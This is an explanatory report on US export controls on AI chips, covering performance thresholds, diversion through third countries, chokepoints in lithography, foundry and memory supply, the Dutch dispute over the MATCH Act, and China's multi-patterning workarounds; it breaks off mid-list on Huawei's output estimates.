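# Export Controls on AI Chips: Supply Chokepoints, Serial-Number Tracing and Customs Seizure, and Where Each Fails

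## What US export controls on AI chips restrict and how they are enforced

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the servers built around those processors, mainly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. AI chips can help with both medical diagnosis and the modeling of nuclear explosions, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

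A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and many exports need none. According to *What is a reexport?*, a BIS guide for foreign companies, whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it will end up, and who will use it for what purpose. A license exception lets a seller ship without applying if the shipment meets set conditions. For AI chips, the applicant must attach a purchase order, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on it, according to the regulation text on CustomsMobile. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications, and BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the President. A company that ships without a required license risks civil penalties, loss of its right to receive US goods, and prosecution by the Justice Department.

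### Which chips the rules cover

The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a code. AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090; together these are "advanced computing items." What puts a chip on the list is mostly its total processing performance (TPP). BIS gives the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

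TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Manufacturers conventionally count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. Including it puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on one scale.

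Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a total of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, but each has twice the weight, so the total is the same. If a chip's formats give different totals, the rule uses the highest one, excluding manufacturers' figures for sparse data, where the chip speeds up by skipping zeros.

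The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. BIS added a second test in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power by combining more, smaller chips (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). This test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 meets the strictest definition if its performance density is at least 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, so many gaming graphics cards are exempt.

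TPP does not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, although it has more and faster memory and runs many AI tasks faster. Later chips have higher TPPs. The National Law Review (2026) puts AMD's MI325X at 20,919, Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 and its B300 at about 54,000.

### Which countries, and how BIS decides

BIS sorts foreign countries into lettered groups. Country Group D contains countries of concern, with a numbered column for each reason. Column D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review counts 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS notes in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* that the membership follows the State Department's embargo notices. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules always name it alongside the group. Malaysia is not in Group D.

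The strictest chip controls also apply to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. Without this rule, a Chinese company could easily get around the controls by opening a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

An exporter that needs a license may still get one, depending on the policy under which officials review the application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant provides enough evidence to overturn the presumption. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of the transaction without a presumption either way. BIS adopted a third policy, a presumption of approval, in October 2023 for most chip sales that needed a license and went to countries outside D:5. The review policy also affects whether exporters apply. When BIS moved some chips for China from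 a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more applications a year from that change alone.

### One server, from a US factory to Malaysia to China

Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys a US-built server with eight H100s, which total 126,656 TPP. Shipping it from the United States is an export. Until November 19, 2026, BIS enforced no general license requirement for Malaysia, so the seller could have shipped the server without a license to an ordinary Malaysian buyer, but not to one with a Chinese parent. The seller now needs a license for any Malaysian buyer unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

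Some months later the data center sells the server to another Malaysian company. Even if the server never leaves its rack, the sale is an in-country transfer, a change of user or use within one foreign country. The new owner then flies the server to Shenzhen, which is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. US law applies to both steps because, under Part 734 of the EAR, US-origin goods stay subject to the regulations wherever they are.

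Reexporting the server from Malaysia to Shenzhen requires a license, and BIS presumes denial. The same server shipped directly from the United States could now qualify for case-by-case review, because BIS eased its policy in January 2026 only for exports from the United States. If the original seller planned the whole journey, the stop in Malaysia makes no legal difference, because BIS treats goods that pass through one country on the way to another as an export to the final destination.

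Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, place or use that the US government has not authorized. In this example it happens after the first sale, and the first seller may have told the truth on every form. US law still applies to the server abroad, where US officials have less power to enforce it. BIS may investigate a buyer before it grants a license and inspect the goods after delivery, but its officials must act with due care abroad and, as far as possible, follow the host country's laws.

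### How the rules changed, and who objects

BIS issued the first controls on October 7, 2022, covering AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. In October 2023 it added the density test, extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries and closed the route through foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. US companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, JD Supra reported, and BIS changed its review policy for chips of that class on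 January 15, 2026. On November 16, 2026 BIS filed an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, before the public comment period ended. The rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, introduced license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, and restricted chip sales to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

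The government's stated purpose has been fairly constant. BIS (2023) wrote that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the US military and its allies, and that such models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems. How much to sell is less settled. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, defended H200 sales in a BIS press release, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." After the November 2026 rule, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that Chinese companies could buy the more powerful Blackwell chips (the B200's family) after two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. On that view, the US would aim to stay a few years ahead and raise the threshold as chips improve.

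The Chinese government rejects the security argument. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" refers to the kind of authority that reexport rules depend on, under which Washington regulates a sale between, say, a Malaysian company and a Chinese one. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

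Chip companies object mostly on commercial grounds. Commenters told BIS that the 2022 rule was too complex for most exporters to follow and costly to comply with, and a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips. BIS conceded that unilateral controls can put a country's companies at a disadvantage, and said it was keeping them as narrow as it could. It was less sympathetic to requests for more notice, because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The industry's most prominent opponent of the controls was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The strength of the commercial objection depends on how good the Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips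 are, and people who follow the industry disagree about that.

### Chokepoints, traceability and interception

License requirements for AI chips are harder to enforce against smugglers than to write. The United States relies on supply chokepoints, serial-number tracing and customs seizure, which act on different parts of the supply chain.

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers and substitutes that whoever controls the suppliers controls access to the product. Chokepoint controls restrict who can make advanced chips. GAO notes that production of these chips depends on a handful of suppliers, in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and elsewhere, sometimes for a single step. The US government reaches foreign suppliers partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment. If a Chinese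 designer cannot get its processor manufactured anywhere, there are no chips to smuggle. The method appeals to officials because they need to watch only a few large companies with a lot to lose.

Supply chokepoints limit who can make advanced chips. They don't stop the resale of an H100 that a Taiwanese factory legally made for Nvidia and that Nvidia's customers then sold to a data center in Malaysia. Global sales are legal and large, and after the first sale neither the factory nor the companies that make its equipment can control where the chip goes.

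Traceability is meant to cover that gap. It is the ability to establish, from records and identifiers, where a chip or server is after its sale and who holds it. The tools include serial numbers, reports that exporters file, and end-use checks, in which officials visit a site to confirm that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. With good records, an investigator who finds a server in Shenzhen can trace it back to the Malaysian company that passed it on, and a seller can refuse that company's next order. But much of the information comes from the people holding the goods, who have reason to lie if they are diverting them. Records also can't stop diversion by themselves, and by the time an inspector finds that a server is missing, it may already be running in China.

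Interception means that officers detain or seize goods in transit. It can work even when every document is false, provided someone opens the crate or has a reason to suspect it. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security does this at the port of exit. But US officers have no ground to hold a server that leaves on a lawful sale to Malaysia. If it is then illegally shipped onward from a Malaysian airport, Malaysia decides whether to open the crate. Customs officers also see far more cargo than they can search, so they need the leads that good tracing would give them.

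A Chinese company can also get the computing power without the chip by renting time on a server in Malaysia. The server's serial number is in order, and customs officers have nothing to seize. For years, companies widely believed such rentals were legal. BIS now says that some of them broke its rules as early as 2023, a reading that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

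## Why a few suppliers can block access to advanced chips

An H100 is easy to resell and very hard to make, which is the attraction of controlling its makers and their suppliers. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Only a few firms supply the stage of production in question.
2. Buyers cannot replace those firms within the period that matters.
3. A government can compel the firms to refuse a customer.
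4. What the firms withhold matters to the purpose of the control.

How long "the period that matters" lasts depends on the purpose. A supplier that takes five years to replace is enough if a government wants to keep a rival two or three years behind, but not if it wants to keep the rival from ever making advanced chips. BIS stated a modest aim when it restricted memory for AI processors in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives the goal as to "slow" Chinese attempts to produce advanced AI chips at home.

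A chokepoint depends on whether buyers can turn to another supplier, not just on market share. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). These chips are an older generation that carmakers and electronics firms use heavily. If Beijing stopped exporting them, buyers would face shortages and higher prices, but foundries elsewhere already make them and could expand. A company with a small market share can still be essential to an export control, because a blocked customer will go to whichever supplier is still selling. To keep Chinese firms from buying a part that three companies make, Washington has to stop all three.

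Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to enforce than controls on finished chips because they only have to bind the few companies that make the machines. The machines are also hard to smuggle and need years of spare parts, software updates and repairs from their manufacturers. A control on finished chips, such as the license requirement for H100s, has to stop every owner from passing them to prohibited buyers, and a smuggled chip works as well as one bought legally. Machine controls take longer to have an effect, since factories that already have their machines keep producing chips.

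### Weaponized interdependence and its warning

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) developed the theory behind this kind of control in *Weaponized interdependence*. Global networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to use that authority. It can monitor what passes through the hub or deny an adversary access. Farrell and Newman call denying access the "chokepoint effect." Their two case studies were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

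Chip production fits this theory only in part. SWIFT is a hub because each bank wants to be where the other banks are, so a Chinese rival could work perfectly and still have few members. The leading chip suppliers are hubs because their work is so difficult to copy, and a Chinese lithography machine that matched the best ones would have customers at once. China can therefore escape the chokepoint without persuading anyone else to join it, provided its engineers can match those suppliers. It is also harder for the United States to establish authority over the hubs in chip production, since most of them are in other countries.

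Farrell and Newman warn that states can overuse these tools. Each use of a chokepoint gives targeted states, and those that fear becoming targets, more reason to leave the network or build their own. There is some evidence of this in chipmaking. The broker Bernstein estimated that Chinese suppliers' share of the chipmaking tools sold in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reported. But BIS notes that Chinese leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so the controls probably explain only part of the rise.

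### How EUV lithography works

Lithography is the step in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be, according to a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the printing process, which manufacturers can improve within limits. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, reports in *Lenses and mirrors* that its best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines reach an aperture of 1.35. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines reach 0.33 or, in the newest type, 0.55.

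DUV machines of that kind use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, which gives about 143 when divided by their numerical aperture of 1.35. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which gives about 41 for the standard machine and 25 for the newest. For the same k1, a standard EUV machine therefore prints lines about three and a half times finer than the best DUV machine can in a single exposure. Chipmakers can get finer patterns from DUV by exposing a wafer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

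EUV light is hard to produce. According to ASML, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber at 70 meters per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, then a much stronger pulse vaporizes it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma emits EUV light. It reaches around 220,000°C, according to *The light behind the digital age* by ZEISS, the German company that makes the machine's optics. More droplets per second produce more light, which lets the machine process more wafers per hour. The trade journalist Paul van Gerven (2017) put the rate at 40,000 droplets a second; ZEISS now puts it at 60,000.

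Next the machine has to deliver the light to the wafer. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the light travels through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors where DUV machines use lenses. No single surface reflects enough EUV light, so ZEISS coats its mirrors with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick. The spacing makes the faint reflections from each layer reinforce one another, so the mirror reflects up to 70% of the light. Even at that rate, ten reflections in a row would leave less than 3% of the original light, so the source has to be very powerful.

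A large mirror collects light from the plasma, and a flow of hydrogen keeps tin debris off it. More mirrors spread the light evenly over the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. In a DUV machine, light shines through the mask, but an EUV mask is a multilayer mirror. The mask maker coats it with a material that absorbs EUV and etches the circuit pattern into the coating, so only the pattern reflects light. A tiny flaw in the mask can ruin every chip printed from it.

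The last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto the wafer, which has a coating called resist. Light changes how easily a chemical developer dissolves the resist. After the developer washes part of it away, other machines etch the silicon or add material through the gaps. According to ZEISS, the chipmaker repeats the exposure up to 100 times to build up a chip's structure.

### Why only ASML sells the machines

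IEEE's reference page *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* names ASML as the only commercial manufacturer of EUV machines. Part of the reason is how long the technology took to develop. ZEISS hosted a workshop with ASML, chipmakers and research institutes in 1995, completed a prototype of the optics in 2010 and delivered the first series-produced set in 2012. The first phones with chips made using EUV went on sale in 2018, 23 years after the workshop.

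ASML also depends on specialized suppliers. ZEISS has supplied the optics for all of ASML's lithography machines since the late 1980s. Each of its optical systems weighs 3.5 tons and has more than 35,000 parts, and the company has filed more than 1,500 patents related to EUV. TRUMPF, another German company, makes the laser. A rival would need to recreate the work of all three companies and then make the machine reliable. Current machines process more than 170 wafers an hour, according to IEEE. China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine, but ASML's history suggests that turning a prototype into a factory tool can take years.

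A second manufacturer would also have few sales over which to spread an enormous development cost, since ZEISS has delivered only a little over 300 EUV optical systems in total. China's government may be willing to ignore that, because it wants the machines for reasons other than profit.

Even customers not affected by export controls have trouble getting enough machines. *ASML Aktie* (2026), an investor site report, says that ASML's revenue rose 55% in the third quarter of 2026, to €11.7 billion, and that its managers expect demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed planned capacity.

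### Fabrication at TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's AI processors. Its share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce. The share was 69.9% for all of 2025, up from 64.4% a year earlier (Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026)).

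Overall market share is a poor guide to who can make an AI processor, because it covers every kind of chip, including cheap ones for appliances. The next two companies, Samsung of South Korea and China's SMIC, had 5.9% and 5.4% in the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). But Samsung has EUV machines and is shipping 2-nanometer chips, while SMIC cannot buy an EUV machine. TSMC's share of the most advanced production is what matters here, and it is probably higher than its overall share.

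The main alternatives to TSMC are Samsung, in South Korea, and Intel, in the United States. Samsung's 2-nanometer process still has trouble with yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, according to a Counterpoint Research report summarized in UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026). The few firms that might replace TSMC are therefore in countries where Washington has at least as much influence as it has in Taiwan.

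Capacity is also tight. The Tribune reported that demand for AI servers and other products had filled TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer lines. UDN quoted the analyst Lu Hsing-chih, who expected TSMC to be using all of its capacity by the end of 2026. TSMC was spending $62 billion on expansion that year, and Lu thought the figure could pass $93 billion in 2027. A government that wanted to replace TSMC would be trying to catch up with a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on expansion each year.

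### Memory and packaging

An AI processor needs data as fast as it can calculate, and ordinary memory chips are too slow to supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. BIS wrote in 2024 that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so it regarded HBM as a chokepoint.

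BIS defines the HBM stacks it controls by memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by area in square millimeters. Exports to China require a license if the density is above 2. A stack with 800 gigabytes per second of bandwidth and an area of 110 square millimeters would score about 7.3. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It chose density instead of total bandwidth because designers could otherwise avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. It had added a density test for processors to prevent the same workaround.

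The memory chokepoint may weaken sooner than the one in lithography, because making memory depends less on EUV than making processors does. The Chinese memory companies CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

In advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor and its HBM on a shared base with very fine wiring. UDN listed packaging among the services in short supply in mid-2026. A control on packaging alone would be weak, though, because many firms do packaging work, including some Chinese ones, and some US and allied companies run packaging plants in China.

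BIS dealt with this by controlling the memory that goes into the plants. The 2024 rule has a license exception that lets US and allied companies send less advanced HBM, with a density below 3.3, to such plants. The sender must track what the plant receives and returns, and must resolve any discrepancy or report it to BIS. The exception doesn't cover a Chinese company that buys HBM for its own processors, and BIS presumes denial if that company applies for a license.

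### How US rules apply to foreign companies

The main US legal tool against foreign suppliers is the foreign direct product rule, which the first Trump administration used against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. BIS wrote versions for AI chips and supercomputers in October 2022 and added two for chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

Each version has conditions about the item and conditions about where it is going or who will receive it. In the equipment versions, an item can qualify in any of three ways:

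- It is the direct product of US technology or software that BIS controls.
- A factory made it using a major piece of equipment that is itself the product of US technology or software.
- It contains a component, such as a chip, that came from a factory of that kind.

The last condition is very broad. Modern chipmaking machines contain chips, and BIS found US tools so common in chip factories that it presumes any chip was made in a factory with at least one. It told exporters to treat even one chip in a covered machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. A lithography machine designed and assembled in Europe by a European company can fall under US law because of a controller chip inside it.

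Foreign goods with a small proportion of controlled US parts are usually outside the regulations. BIS also removed this exemption for covered equipment that contains a US-origin chip and is going to China.

One of the December 2024 versions covers the most sensitive equipment when the seller knows it is going to Macau or a D:5 country. The other covers a wider range of equipment for particular companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. BIS said it needed the new versions because Chinese chipmakers had kept buying foreign tools that depended on US technology.

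BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies can ship covered equipment from those countries without a US license if they have no Chinese parent. BIS explained that these governments belong to international export control groups and have the power to control such equipment themselves. That doesn't fully explain the list, because South Korea belongs to the main group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, but isn't included. Taiwan isn't on the list either. Companies in either place can still avoid the US license requirement if their government adopts equivalent controls.

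The exemption covers equipment only, so the rules affect the main suppliers differently:

| Supplier | Product | Sale to a Chinese company in China |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Chipmaking equipment | Exempt from the US equipment rule; the Dutch or Japanese government decides |
| South Korean and Taiwanese toolmakers | Chipmaking equipment | US license for covered equipment, unless their government has equivalent controls |
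| SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | HBM | US license, with a presumption of denial |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | AI chips of a Chinese company's own design | US license if the chip exceeds the thresholds |

The restriction on TSMC depends on knowing who the customer is, and some customers have lied about that. BIS wrote that this control is meant to keep a company in China from sending its designs to a foundry in a third country.

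### What the Netherlands did when Washington asked

The Dutch record is the best evidence on whether a government can compel these suppliers. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The machine had too little US content for Washington to block the sale itself, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. So Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and US officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export license lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

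In 2023 the Dutch government began to require licenses for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, the NXT:2000 series and above. That October the United States unilaterally restricted two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, citing their American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licenses from two governments. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the American wording on lithography and took over the licensing of both models, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian account of Reuters reporting.

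ASML complied each time, but the lasting controls were Dutch, and they still let Chinese companies buy many DUV machines. Those companies bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, IO+ reported. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Buyers who expect tighter controls have an incentive to stock up before they take effect.

### The dispute over the MATCH Act

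Members of both parties in Congress tried to close that gap in April 2026 with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would restrict all of ASML's immersion DUV machines, which project light through a layer of water to print finer patterns, and the original text would have ended repairs to machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to match the US rules, after which BIS could apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. The Senate text allows one waiver of up to 90 days, and the House text sets a 240-day limit, Amuse on X reported. Under either version, Chinese buyers would have roughly as long to stockpile as under the six-month delay that BIS once refused.

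Its supporters argue that selling the machines doesn't bring lasting influence over China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that Beijing will use them to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, Farrell and Newman's warning about overuse matters much less here, because China would develop a way around the chokepoint whether or not Washington used it.

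The Dutch government rejects the bill but not the controls. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Bloomberg that the Netherlands also wants to keep sensitive technology from harming its security, but must do so voluntarily, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. Elsewhere he said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls together. The White House told European officials that the bill was Congress's idea, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian report on Politico's coverage.

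Some objections to the controls are financial. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20%, or roughly €9 billion, in 2026. Critics add that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. That argument is weaker for ASML, because other customers want more machines than it can build and could buy some of those that would have gone to China.

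A ban on servicing would affect machines that China already owns. IO+ reported that without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A servicing ban is therefore a stronger measure than a ban on new sales, which comes after years of stockpiling. But Chinese companies could respond by hiring ASML's local staff, taking the machines apart and copying them. Hindustan Times quoted a pseudonymous lithography veteran who expected the machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to develop its own.

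Washington has strong means of compelling ASML against the wishes of the Dutch government, since ASML needs American components, software and customers. But China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could face punishment whichever government it obeyed.

The Netherlands also has leverage, because American chipmakers need ASML's machines. Prime Minister Rob Jetten declined to say whether he would use it but ruled nothing out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. If he did, ASML would lose its best customers. Still, the 2019 and 2024 outcomes came from Dutch decisions, and no one has yet tested what ASML would do if the Dutch government told it to keep selling.

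That test came closer in early December 2026, when congressional leaders agreed to add the bill to the annual defense act, which Congress almost always passes, as Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had softened the servicing ban to a requirement that toolmakers get US permission to maintain restricted machines in China. US officials would then decide, license by license, how long a Dutch company could keep those machines running.

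## How China makes advanced chips without the newest lithography machines

SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot buy EUV machines, but it uses DUV machines from ASML and the Japanese company Nikon to make chips about as dense as those from a TSMC process that uses EUV for several layers. Chinese companies can therefore make advanced chips despite the control on EUV machines, but only by a slower and more wasteful method. The case for the control depends on how much slower and more wasteful that method is.

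### How several exposures print what one cannot

Chipmakers describe how fine a layer is by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. In the Rayleigh formula, k1 cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure, so the narrowest line that the best DUV machine can print in one exposure is 0.25 × 143, or about 36 nanometers. With a gap of the same width, the pitch is about 72 nanometers, and in production the limit is nearer 80. The finest wiring in SMIC's newest process has a pitch of 32.5 nanometers. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured this for the research firm SemiAnalysis by cutting up a Huawei phone chip and examining slices of it under an electron microscope.

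The simplest way around the limit is to divide the pattern between two masks. The chipmaker prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies fresh resist and prints the rest in the gaps, so neither exposure needs finer detail than the machine can print. Alignment is difficult because the second set of lines has to land midway between the first. If the lines are 20 nanometers wide and 20 apart, a miss of 5 nanometers, which engineers call overlay error, narrows the gap on one side by a quarter. Lines that touch cause a short circuit.

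Self-aligned patterning avoids most of the alignment error between separate exposures. The chipmaker prints widely spaced temporary lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film off the flat surfaces so that it remains only on the sides of each line. Dissolving the temporary lines leaves two thin walls in place of each one, and these walls become the pattern for etching the wafer. This doubles the number of lines, and their spacing depends on the film's thickness rather than on where a second exposure lands. Repeating the procedure on the walls gives four lines for each original one.

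Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints the silicon fins of its transistors at a pitch of 128 nanometers and then halves that pitch twice, to 32 nanometers. The finest wiring layer also needs this quadruple patterning, and the next two layers, with pitches of 38 and 40 nanometers, need double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found no wiring in TSMC's comparable N6 process that needed more than double patterning.

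The self-aligned method makes only parallel lines, so the chipmaker has to cut them into a circuit with further exposures, which do need precise alignment. Small variations in film thickness and etching also add up. As a result, the edges of features end up further from their intended positions as the patterning gets more aggressive, according to Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*.

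Each round adds time for coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors, Tom's Hardware reported. TSMC takes about three months with similar processes. Patterning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the estimate includes packaging and any time that wafers spend waiting for a free machine. The longer production time means SMIC's engineers wait longer to find out whether a change worked, so they improve the process more slowly.

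### What extra steps do to yield

Each added step increases the chance of ruining a chip. The calculation below shows how quickly that risk grows, using illustrative inputs that don't come from SMIC or TSMC.

A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 143 dies (the individual pieces of silicon that go into chips) of 400 square millimeters each. Suppose that each critical step leaves 99% of those dies unharmed, and that flaws strike at random. After N steps the share of good dies is:

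yield = 0.99^N

Raising the number of critical steps from 40 to 100 cuts the yield from 67% to 37%, so the factory gets 52 good dies instead of 96.

Larger dies have lower yields because each one covers more of the wafer and so tends to contain more flaws. The exponent N is proportional to die area, so for a die of 665 square millimeters it is 665 ÷ 400 times its value for a die of 400 square millimeters.

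| Die size | Dies per wafer | Good dies, 40 steps | Good dies, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 143 | 96 | 52 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 41 | 15 |

Real yields can be better than those in the table, because flaws tend to cluster and designers can switch off a chip's faulty cores and still sell it. But the table helps explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its most capable AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. The research group Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. In the table's 100-step column, the smaller die gives about twice as much working silicon per wafer.

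### SMIC's process and Huawei's processors

SMIC's newest process, N+3, is its third version of a 7-nanometer process. The term "7-nanometer" refers to a generation of technology, not to any one measurement. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. TechInsights, a competing teardown company, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometer processes. The two findings are compatible because N6 is itself an improved 7-nanometer process.

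Density is also a poor guide to performance. The Kirin 9030, the Huawei phone chip in the SemiAnalysis teardown, performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, and some from the advantage of TSMC's newer processes over N6.

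No measured yield for SMIC is public, and taking a chip apart can't reveal one because faulty chips aren't sold. *Микроэлектроника* (2026), on the Russian trade site MForum.ru, repeats a rumor that the yield of SMIC's 7-nanometer process is 30%. According to 3DTested, TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected SMIC's N+3 process to face "significant yield challenges" because of its tight wiring.

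Estimates of output differ just as widely:

- Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that Huawei meant to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line (IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025)).
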